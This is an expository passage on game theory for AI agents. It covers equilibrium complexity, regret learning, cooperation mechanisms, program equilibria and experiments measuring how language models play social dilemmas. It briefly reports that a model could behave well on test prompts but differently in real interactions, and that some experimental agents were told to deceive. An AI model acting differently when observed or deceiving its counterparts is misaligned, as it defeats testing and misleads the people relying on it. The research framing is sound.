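Finding a Nash equilibrium isn't classed as NP-complete because that label applies to yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "does this game have a Nash equilibrium?" is always yes. Deciding whether a game has an equilibrium with a total payoff above some threshold, however, is NP-hard. No one has proved that PPAD problems are intractable, and such a proof would also settle P versus NP.

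### Approximate equilibria and the refuted hypothesis

An approximate equilibrium may be good enough for the agents. With all payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a pair of strategies is an ε-approximate equilibrium if neither agent can gain more than ε by switching. *Playing Large Games Using Simple Strategies* (Lipton, Markakis and Mehta, 2003) gives an algorithm, based on sampling, for finding one when two agents have *n* actions each.

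Given any Nash equilibrium, A and B can each replace their strategy with a list of *k* actions drawn at random from it, giving each draw a weight of 1/*k*. If *k* is at least 12 ln *n*/ε², the sampling errors are small enough, for all *n* actions at once, that the two lists have a positive chance of forming an ε-approximate equilibrium, so at least one such pair exists. The algorithm can find one without being given the original equilibrium by checking every pair of lists. There are at most *n<sup>k</sup>* lists per agent, so the running time is *n*<sup>O(log *n*/ε²)</sup>, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

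This result is theoretical rather than practical, because with 1,000 actions and ε = 0.5 the lists have 332 entries and there are more than 10³⁰⁰ of them. A much faster method works for that ε. It starts with any action for A, finds B's best reply to it, and then finds A's best reply to that. B plays its reply, and A splits its probability equally between its two actions. A then plays a best reply at least half the time, and B's action is a best reply to what A plays at least half the time, so neither can gain more than 0.5 by switching. In 2022, Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis reduced the ε that can be guaranteed in polynomial time to about 1/3.

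The evidence that no algorithm can reach every small ε in polynomial time relied on assumptions related to the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of *n* true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps for some constant *c* above zero.

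The hypothesis is false. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that an OpenAI algorithm from October 2026 needs only about 2<sup>O(*n* log log *n*/√log *n*)</sup> steps. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains an independent refutation, and an internal Claude model found the core of it without human input. The strong version of the hypothesis, SETH, is also false. But as Computational Complexity points out, a consequence of a false hypothesis can still be true, so each result about equilibria needs to be checked separately.

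PPAD-completeness is unaffected, because the translations between problems that prove it assume nothing about 3-SAT.

Braverman, Ko and Weinstein assumed ETH in their 2015 paper, *Approximating the Best Nash Equilibrium in n<sup>o(log n)</sup>-Time Breaks the Exponential Time Hypothesis*. They concluded that finding an approximate equilibrium whose total payoff is close to the highest possible takes roughly *n*<sup>log *n*</sup> steps. The premise of that conclusion no longer holds, but the reduction behind it does. A polynomial-time algorithm for the equilibrium problem would still solve 3-SAT in about 2<sup>√*n*</sup> steps, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The OpenAI algorithm is far slower than that, so anyone who doubts that 3-SAT can be solved that quickly still has a reason to doubt that the equilibrium problem can be solved in polynomial time.

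For finding just any approximate equilibrium, the matching lower bound dates from 2016 and rests on a different assumption, often called ETH for PPAD, that the end-of-path problem takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, where *n* is the size of the program that computes the arrows. The usual statement ignores logarithmic factors in the exponent. The new algorithm applies to the end-of-path problem, which can be rewritten as a 3-SAT problem of proportional size, but it saves less than one logarithmic factor in the exponent. It therefore doesn't contradict the usual assumption, though it would contradict a version that counted logarithmic factors. The AI-produced papers in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) include a "quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD", the kind of theorem that carries hardness over from exact problems to approximate ones with little loss.

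*Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited* (Lu, 2026) studies games on a network in which each player's payoff depends on at most Δ others. Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists takes longer as the network's pathwidth, a measure of how tangled it is, increases. With two strategies per player, Δ = 4 and a pathwidth of 3, the dominant factor in the running time is 2¹⁵ = 32,768 for the standard method and 2⁹ = 512 for Lu's. Lu argues that the new method is probably optimal, since improving it would refute a hypothesis called pw-SETH. The refutation of SETH does not refute pw-SETH, which is a weaker claim that limits how fast algorithms can be in terms of pathwidth rather than the number of variables.

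None of this makes equilibria easier to compute in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the OpenAI algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

### Regret matching

Agents that cannot calculate an equilibrium can still learn from experience. An agent's regret for an action is how much more it would have earned by always taking that action, given what the others did. After *T* rounds, agent *i*'s regret for action *b* is

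*R<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup>*(*b*) = Σ<sub>*t*=1</sub><sup>*T*</sup> [*u<sub>i</sub>*(*b*, *a<sub>−i</sub><sup>t</sup>*) − *u<sub>i</sub>*(*a<sup>t</sup>*)],

where *a<sup>t</sup>* is the combination of actions in round *t*. In regret matching, the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to its regret, counting negative regrets as zero. If no regret is positive, it chooses at random.

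Here are five rounds of the server game in which both agents use the rule. The last two columns give the regrets for insisting and yielding after each round.

| Round | A | B | Payoffs | A's regrets | B's regrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | insists | insists | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| 2 | yields | yields | 6, 6 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | insists | yields | 7, 2 | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| 4 | insists | yields | 7, 2 | 1, 0 | −3, 2 |
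| 5 | insists | yields | 7, 2 | 1, −1 | −5, 2 |

In round 1 both agents choose at random and happen to crash the server. Each would have earned 2 more by yielding, so in round 2 both are certain to yield, and each then finds that insisting would have earned 1 more. In round 3 each insists with probability 1/3, and this time A insists and B yields. From then on B has no positive regret for insisting and always yields. A has a 50% chance of yielding in round 4 but happens to insist, and after that its regret for yielding is no longer positive. The agents have settled into a pure equilibrium that favours A, though different draws in round 3 could have led to one that favours B.

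A's total regret stays at 1 and B's at 2, so their average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The rule also makes the expected average regret shrink towards zero against any opponent. It sets the probabilities so that the changes in the regrets, each weighted by the current positive regret, cancel out on average. The expected sum of the squared positive regrets therefore grows each round by no more than the squares of the changes. In this game no change exceeds 2, so after *T* rounds the expected sum of squares is at most 4*T* and the expected regret is at most 2√*T*. After 10,000 rounds this is at most 0.02 per round.

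The link to equilibrium is little more than bookkeeping. Let *p*(*a*) be the fraction of rounds in which the agents played combination *a*. Dividing the regret by *T* gives

*R<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup>*(*b*)/*T* = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *p*(*a*) [*u<sub>i</sub>*(*b*, *a<sub>−i</sub>*) − *u<sub>i</sub>*(*a*)].

If the right-hand side is at most zero for every agent and action, *p* is a coarse correlated equilibrium. So when every agent's average regret goes to zero, the record of play approaches the set of such equilibria. No agent needs to know the others' payoffs or even that it is in a game.

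*A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) uses a finer kind of regret. Each agent checks whether yielding would have been better in only the rounds where it insisted. If this regret vanishes for every pair of actions, play approaches the narrower set of ordinary correlated equilibria.

### Cycles and the replicator equation

These results concern the record of play, but the agents' current strategies may never settle. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) call a learning rule uncoupled if an agent's adjustments don't depend on the other agents' payoffs. Their paper, *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, showed that among rules that adjust strategies smoothly in response to current play, no uncoupled rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game. To reach a mixed equilibrium, for instance, B would have to settle on probabilities that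 depend on A's payoffs, which its rule ignores. Rules that experiment at random can do better, but they search by trial and error, which becomes very slow with many agents.

The replicator equation makes the cycling visible. It comes from evolutionary biology and describes a population in which strategies that earn more than average become more common:

*ẋ<sub>a</sub>* = *x<sub>a</sub>* (*u<sub>a</sub>* − *ū*).

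Here *x<sub>a</sub>* is the share of the population using strategy *a*, *ẋ<sub>a</sub>* its rate of change, *u<sub>a</sub>* the strategy's expected payoff and *ū* the population's average payoff. Suppose agents from a large population play the server game in random pairs, and 60% of them insist. Insisting earns 7 × 0.4 = 2.8 and yielding earns 3.6, so the average is 3.12 and the share of insisters changes at a rate of 0.6 × (2.8 − 3.12) = −0.192. The share keeps falling toward 1/3, the probability of insisting in the mixed equilibrium. If the agents instead come from two separate populations, one for A's role and one for B's, almost any initial difference between the populations grows until one always insists and the other always yields.

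The attacker and defender never settle at all. Let *x* be the probability of attacking the valuable server and *y* the probability of guarding it. The equations become

*ẋ* = *x*(1 − *x*)(3 − 4*y*) and *ẏ* = *y*(1 − *y*)(4*x* − 1).

If both start at 1/2, the attacker moves towards the more valuable server and the defender follows. Once *y* exceeds 3/4, the attacker shifts towards the less valuable server, the defender eventually follows, and the cycle repeats. Differentiating shows that the product *x*(1 − *x*)³*y*³(1 − *y*) stays constant over time. It is 1/256, about 0.004, at the starting point but about 0.011 at the equilibrium (*x* = 1/4, *y* = 3/4). Play therefore circles the equilibrium and never reaches it, although the long-run averages of *x* and *y* equal their equilibrium values. *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2018) proves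 that a broad family of no-regret learning rules behaves this way in zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every action.

A designer who deploys the final version of a trained agent may get whatever point of the cycle training stopped at. An average over all the versions is much closer to the equilibrium.

### Potential games

Some games rule out cycles when agents change their actions one at a time. Monderer and Shapley (1996), in *Potential Games*, studied games with a single function Φ that tracks everybody's incentives. Whenever one agent changes its action while the others keep theirs, Φ changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff:

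*u<sub>i</sub>*(*b<sub>i</sub>*, *a<sub>−i</sub>*) − *u<sub>i</sub>*(*a<sub>i</sub>*, *a<sub>−i</sub>*) = Φ(*b<sub>i</sub>*, *a<sub>−i</sub>*) − Φ(*a<sub>i</sub>*, *a<sub>−i</sub>*).

Φ rises whenever one agent improves its payoff by changing its own action. There are finitely many combinations of actions, so Φ can't rise forever and these improvements must stop. When they stop, no agent can gain by changing its action alone, so the agents are at a pure Nash equilibrium.

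Robert Rosenthal had shown in 1973 that congestion games have such a function. One is the earlier example of four agents choosing among six resources, where an agent's cost is the number of agents on its resource. Because agents want lower costs, the function falls with each improving move instead of rising. It adds 1 + 2 + … + *m* for each resource with *m* agents. When all four agents share one resource, the function is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. If one agent moves to an empty resource, its cost falls from 4 to 1 and the function falls by the same 3, to 7. A second such move lowers the function to 5 and a third to 4, when each agent has a resource to itself.

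The argument fails if the four agents all move at once. Four copies that react identically would keep moving together to the same empty resource, and each would still have a cost of 4. Random delays would prevent this. More complicated congestion games can also take exponentially many steps.

### Games with a changing state

So far each round has been the same game. In a Markov game, also called a stochastic game, actions change a shared state as well as earning payoffs. Its description adds a set of states *s*, a probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) of moving to state *s*′ after the combination of actions *a*, and a discount factor γ below 1 that sets how much later payoffs count. Lloyd Shapley introduced these games in 1953 and solved the two-player zero-sum case with the equation

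*V*(*s*) = val[ *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′) ].

The bracket is a payoff table for the current state. Each entry is the immediate payoff *r* plus the discounted value of what follows, and "val" is the table's minimax value. If we start from any guess for *V* and apply the equation repeatedly, each application multiplies the error by at most γ.

Adding a state to the game can change behaviour considerably. Suppose that after a crash the server stays down for the whole next round, in which both agents earn nothing, and that γ = 0.9. In one equilibrium, both agents insist with the same probability *q* whenever the server is up. Let *V* be the value to each agent of a working server. Because the agents randomize, insisting and yielding must both be worth *V*. Yielding is worth 6 − 4*q* + 0.9*V*, so *V* = 60 − 40*q*. Setting the values of insisting and yielding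 equal gives 1 − *q* = *q*(2 + 0.09*V*), and solving the two equations gives *q* ≈ 0.126, compared with 1/3 when a crash does no lasting damage. The longer outage leaves both agents better off, at least in this equilibrium. The chance of a crash while the server is up falls from 11% to 1.6%, and each agent's average discounted payoff rises from 4.67 to about 5.5 per round.

Markov games also make some easy problems hard. In a one-shot game, a coarse correlated equilibrium can be computed with a linear program. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that even approximating one is PPAD-hard in a Markov game if the strategies may depend only on the current state. Results for zero-sum games look more promising, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* includes quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games, which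 are played over a changing state.

### Self-play and response oracles

When a game is too large to store in a table, developers can train an agent by self-play, where it plays against copies of itself and reinforces whatever wins. Hao and colleagues describe two such systems for language models. SPIRAL has two agents play zero-sum language games over several turns and updates all of the model's parameters as they play. MARSHAL includes cooperative games and assigns credit to individual turns. In both cases the skills carried over to other reasoning tasks, but this doesn't show that the agents were near an equilibrium. An agent that only learns to beat its latest copy can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock while appearing to improve at each step.

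Policy-space response oracles, from Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues' *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), deal with this by keeping the old strategies. The method has a loop of four steps:

1. Play all the strategies collected so far against one another and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Solve that small game, for instance for a Nash equilibrium.
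3. Train a new strategy for each player that does as well as possible against the opponent's equilibrium mixture.
4. Add the new strategies to the collection and repeat, until the new ones no longer gain anything.

In rock, paper, scissors, if the collection starts with only rock, the first addition is paper. In the equilibrium of the resulting two-strategy game, both players always play paper, so the next addition is scissors. With all three in the table, the equilibrium gives each a probability of 1/3, no reply does better, and the loop ends. In larger games, the collection may have to grow very large before the loop ends. Training is also only approximate, so failing to find an improvement may mean only that training was too weak. For language models, each pass through the loop can require a new training run.

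### How closely language models play equilibria

A test needs a measure of distance from equilibrium. Hao and colleagues define an agent's deviation gain as the most it could add to its expected reward by changing only its own strategy. This gain is zero for every agent in a Nash equilibrium. If both agents yield in the server game, each has a deviation gain of 1, and if both insist, each has a deviation gain of 2.

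Regret is a similar measure taken over time. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on repeated decision problems and repeated games. The models' regret often grew more slowly than the number of rounds, as it would under a good learning rule, and play between them tended to approach equilibrium. But on some simple sequences of payoffs, even models as advanced as GPT-4 kept accumulating regret. The paper proposes training models directly on regret, which requires no examples of correct actions.

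Low regret is possible only if the agent tries to maximise the payoffs that the researcher counts. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, tested this with games about environmental policy. An industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen each choose between two actions, such as polluting or producing cleanly, so each game has 16 possible outcomes. In 41 of the 53 scenarios, the equilibrium of interest was for all four to take the green action. In the other 12, it was for all four to do the opposite, a "tragedy of the commons". In one of these 12, a trade embargo makes clean production impossible and multiplies the profits from polluting by seven.

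The researchers varied whether the agents received a persona (a short description of their role's motives) and whether they saw the full payoff table. They ran each combination five times on four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. All four agents in a game ran on the same model and chose without seeing one another's choices.

With personas, the models almost never reached the tragedy equilibrium, even when they were shown the payoffs. Removing the personas without showing the payoffs did not change that. When the researchers removed the personas and showed the payoffs, only the two Qwen models often reached the equilibrium, in 65–90% of runs. Llama-8B behaved almost the same in every condition. Mistral-7B became more erratic without a persona but still didn't reach the equilibrium.

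The green scenarios suggest that the Qwen models do not simply maximise payoffs when they aren't told who they are. In those scenarios, the same change cut Qwen-32B's rate of reaching equilibrium from 96.1% to 16.6%, although the payoffs favoured the green outcome. A model that simply followed the payoff table would have done well in both kinds of scenario. Perhaps an instruction to "act strategically" next to a table of numbers makes a model more likely to choose the action that sounds selfish, whatever the numbers are.

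The measure also exaggerates changes in individual behaviour, because a run counts as an equilibrium only if all four agents choose the right action. If they choose independently and are equally reliable, a rate of 96.1% means each is right 99% of the time, and a rate of 16.6% means each is right 64% of the time. Deviation gains would have shown how much payoff the agents lost through their mistakes.

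It is also unclear which payoffs the agents faced. A payoff is supposed to measure success by the agent's own goal, and a persona that describes an activist's motives arguably states that goal. An activist who campaigns at a loss may be giving a best reply according to the persona, though not according to the table. On this reading, the agents didn't ignore their incentives. The researchers had given them two conflicting sets, and the agents followed the one in the persona. Manoranjan and Gaikwad's practical conclusion holds on either reading. Someone who uses such a simulation to predict how industry will respond to a carbon tax may mostly be measuring how they described the industrialist.

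The models in this experiment are small by the standards of late 2026, and each game lasted a single round, so the agents had no chance to learn from a bad result. Hao and colleagues describe a framework called LLM-Nash that treats the prompt guiding an agent's reasoning as the agent's strategy. At equilibrium, no agent would gain by changing only its own prompt, and the resulting play can differ from the Nash equilibrium of the underlying game. This equilibrium may be more useful for predicting how deployed agents behave, since their operators choose prompts and only indirectly choose actions.

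## Making cooperation an equilibrium

Selfish agents won't cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma unless the game changes, and some common remedies don't change it enough. As Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoopEval*, defecting is still the better action if the agents only talk beforehand, if one of them commits to a move first, or if a device sends them private recommendations.

Cooperation can become an equilibrium if the game is repeated, or if agents can see one another's records, use a mediator, sign contracts or read one another's source code. In all five cases agents remain free to defect, but defecting leaves them worse off. The examples again use payoffs of 3 for a lone defector, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator.

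### Repetition

Suppose the same two agents keep playing, and after each round there is another with probability δ. Both use permanent punishment, also known as the grim trigger: cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. If neither ever defects, each expects a total of

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

An agent that defects gets 3 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

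2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so cooperation holds when δ ≥ 1/2. If δ = 0.8, an agent expects 10 points from cooperating and 7 from defecting. The threat is credible because once both agents expect permanent defection, neither gains by cooperating.

Tit for tat is a milder strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's last move. Two agents that use it are also in a Nash equilibrium when δ ≥ 1/2, but the threat is weaker because an agent can do worse by carrying it out. If δ = 0.8 and the other agent defects once, an agent that retaliates makes its payoffs alternate between 3 and 0, which is worth 8.3 points in total, while overlooking the defection restores cooperation and is worth 10.

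Repetition can make cooperation an equilibrium only if agents recognise their partner, observe its moves and don't know which round is the last. If they know which is last, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, hence none in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had older models such as GPT-4o play ten-round dilemmas. The models shifted towards defection near the end, whereas this reasoning predicts defection from the first round.

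Permanent punishment can support many other outcomes. The folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it, concerns the average payoffs that agents can produce by some pattern of play. If these give every agent more than it could guarantee itself, some equilibrium of the repeated game yields them, provided δ is close enough to 1. (With three or more agents, the subgame perfect version needs a mild extra condition.)

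In the prisoner's dilemma each agent can guarantee itself 1. The theorem therefore covers mutual cooperation, but also an arrangement in which A defects every third round while B always cooperates. A then averages 2.33 and B 1.33, and B accepts this because the alternative is permanent defection.

This generality is also a weakness, because the theorem rules out very little. Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't give agents a reason to expect it. Universal defection remains an equilibrium, since no agent gains by cooperating with others who will defect regardless.

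### Reputation

Agents on a large network may rarely meet the same partner twice. A reputation system shows each agent its new partner's past moves, so an agent that cheats one partner loses the cooperation of later ones.

A rule called "standing" can sustain cooperation. All agents start out good, and an agent becomes bad if it defects against a good partner. Agents cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues use in a proof, a bad agent stays bad. Its payoff in any later round is then at most 1, just as under permanent punishment, so the condition for sustaining cooperation is again δ ≥ 1/2, where δ is the probability that the agent plays another round with anyone.

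The rule requires agents to know why another agent defected. Suppose A meets C, who defected against B in the previous round. If B was bad, C followed the rule, but if B was good, C is now bad. A therefore needs B's record too, and perhaps the records of B's earlier partners. Without these records, A can't tell punishment from cheating, and an agent that wants a clean record will stop punishing.

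Reputation also depends on lasting identities. An agent that can return under a new name starts with a good reputation again, and software agents can easily take new names.

### Mediators

A mediator is a third party to which agents may delegate their move. Everyone knows its plan in advance. Suppose a mediator cooperates on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and defects on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. The game then has a third action:

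| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A cooperates** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating never gives A less than defecting does, and it gives A more if B delegates. Both agents can therefore delegate and get 2 each in equilibrium, even if they play only once. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because an agent that delegates alone gets only 1, the same as if it had defected. An agent that cooperates alone gets less than that.

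The mediator must be able to see which agents have delegated to it and act for them, and the agents must trust it to keep to its plan. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of navigation systems, which can jointly plan routes for the cars that follow their directions.

### Contracts with side payments

A contract makes payments between agents depend on what they do. Suppose A and B agree that whoever defects pays the other 2 points:

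| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each agent now gets 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 point would make cooperation the better action. If both cooperate, nobody pays anything.

Once the contract is in force, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. It is still an equilibrium of the larger game that includes signing, because A's signature makes no difference if B refuses to sign. Requiring both agents to sign still matters, however. Tewolde and colleagues cite a result by the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that agents who can only promise payments unilaterally do not reach cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

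Contracts need someone to verify what each agent did and enforce the payment. They also need something that agents can transfer without destroying its value. Money is usually suitable, unlike many heirlooms.

A developer who controls all the agents has a stronger option. *Everyone Contributes! Incentivizing Strategic Cooperation in Multi-LLM Systems* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents MAC-SPGG, a sequential public-goods game in which language models work on a task one after another. Each model's reward includes a share of the group's score, with deductions for its own effort and for the group falling short of a threshold. The developer adds a bonus that grows with both the quality of the model's own contribution and the group's score. With this bonus, contributing is the only subgame perfect equilibrium.

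Unlike contracts, which only move payoffs between agents, this bonus comes from outside the group. It suits a developer who trains a whole team, but agents that work for different users have no one to provide it.

### Programs that read each other's code

Suppose each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, in which neither player can gain by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept in 2004 with a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. The same program had already appeared in papers from 1984 and 1988, according to *Similarity-based cooperative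 equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022).

Exact matching is fragile. Critch (2016) observes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proof instead of matching. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. Arithmetic applies here because logicians can translate statements about programs into statements about numbers. No program can exploit FairBot if the axioms prove only true statements.

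When two FairBots meet, each needs a proof about the other, which seems circular. Both cooperating would be consistent, and so would both defecting. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, settles the matter. It states that if a formal system can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", it can also prove *S* itself. Let *S* be "both FairBots cooperate". The argument then runs as follows:

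1. If *S* had a proof, each FairBot could prove that the other cooperates.
2. Each would then cooperate, which would make *S* true.
3. The formal system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves *S*, so both FairBots find the proof they need and cooperate.

The same argument doesn't work for defection, because FairBot looks only for proofs of cooperation. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages.

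FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although it could safely defect for a payoff of 3. A refinement called PrudentBot also requires a proof that the other program defects against unconditional defectors. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators.

Real programs can't search for proofs forever. Critch showed that a limited search also leads to mutual cooperation if the limit is high enough, but such searches are far too slow to run. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the proof checker Lean to prove what such programs would do. Mutual defection is still a program equilibrium, because a player can always submit a program that ignores its input. But when Duclaux and colleagues applied replicator dynamics to a set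 of eight programs, every simulated population ended in full cooperation, and with a set of ten programs, 97.5% did.

### Simulation instead of proof

A program could also simulate the other program and copy what it does, but two such programs would simulate each other endlessly. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) solves this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response.

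When two such programs meet, one simulation leads to another until some program in the chain cooperates immediately. All the others copy that move, so both players cooperate. If ε is 0.05, the chain contains 20 programs on average.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, and the payoffs support the comparison. An unconditional defector gets 3 points with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε. This is no more than the 2 points from cooperating as long as ε ≤ 1/2. The probability of another simulation, 1 − ε, must therefore be at least 1/2, the same minimum as for the continuation probability in the repeated game. Oesterheld later showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) that simulating and proving programs also cooperate with each other.

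With three players, each program has two others to simulate and starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. This is more than one if ε is below 1/2, so the simulations can multiply without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) shows that a folk theorem holds again if all the programs can read the same source of random numbers. Without shared randomness, simulation can't achieve everything that Tennenholtz's approach can.

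### Partial transparency

Language models are hard to read even for people who have their weights, and outsiders can usually only test them. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player could always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other, the only pure equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. A player could make such a switch by using a model that behaves well on test prompts but differently in the real interaction.

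Partial transparency can be enough to make cooperation an equilibrium. In one experiment, each program received a noisy signal about which of eight programs it faced, and cooperated if the probability that its opponent was one it would cooperate with was at least 80%. When the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. When the required probability was only 50%, the signal had to remove 7% or 14% of the uncertainty, depending on the kind of signal, while requiring certainty made full transparency necessary. The exact thresholds depend on the set of programs.

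### Language models in open-source games

Language models can read and write programs, so researchers can now test these ideas without designing the programs by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing whether models understand such programs. They showed models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled.

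This test measures a narrower skill than program equilibrium requires. It gives tit for tat and unconditional cooperation the same label, although only tit for tat punishes defection.

The researchers then had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each pair of agents went through ten stages, and their programs played a ten-round game in each stage. Before writing a new program, an agent could read its opponent's previous one. The programs could also inspect the opponent's current code. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some were also told to avoid deception and exploitation, and others were told to deceive where it helped.

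In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon settled on simple reciprocal strategies such as tit for tat. Their programs inspected the opponent's code much less after the first stage. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner see the results as encouraging for open-source games, but tit for tat works in any repeated game and doesn't need the opponent's code, so the experiment is better evidence about repetition than about program equilibrium.

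Selection didn't reliably favour the cooperative agents either. Under replicator dynamics, the prisoner's dilemma had one stable population of cooperative agents and another of deceptive ones. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can do so at the other's expense, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

### CoopEval: four mechanisms compared

Tewolde and colleagues tested repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts on the same models and games, and left open-source play for future work. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points.

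The models played four social dilemmas:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0.
- **Public goods:** each of three agents keeps one point or contributes it. The contributions grow by half and everyone shares them equally, so a contributor gets back only half a point of its own contribution.
- **Traveller's dilemma:** two agents each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that many points. Otherwise the agent with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. Undercutting by one pays until both name 2.
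- **Trust:** an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. The partner earns more by keeping them, so the investor holds back.

The repetition and reputation games continued after each round with probability 0.8, and agents saw the last three rounds. One reputation system showed only the partner's own history. A second, "higher-order" system also showed the histories of the partner's earlier partners.

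For mediation and contracts, every agent first proposed a design. The agents then chose one by approval voting, in which each voter approves as many proposals as it likes and the one with the most approvals wins, with ties broken at random. The experiment used a vote because the agents would otherwise have had to coordinate on one of several similar proposals. A winning contract took effect only if every agent then signed it.

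In theory, all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if some outcome gives every agent more than a Nash equilibrium of the original game, agents can get those payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium under mediation or contracts. The same holds for repetition and higher-order reputation if the continuation probability is high enough. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms.

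In practice the mechanisms differed greatly. In this table, 0 is the payoff when all agents defect and 1 is the payoff when all cooperate. The figures for single games are rescaled from the published averages.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Mean | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
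| Reputation, partner's history only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, higher-order | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. When they cooperated under a mechanism, their written reasoning mostly referred to their own payoff and the game's equilibrium, so the mechanisms seem to have worked through self-interest, as they are meant to in theory.

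In most settings, at least one proposed design won every agent's approval 70–90% of the time. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as keeping the point, whatever the others did. Mediation did worse than contracts on average partly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate, even when delegating was in their interest.

### What selection changed

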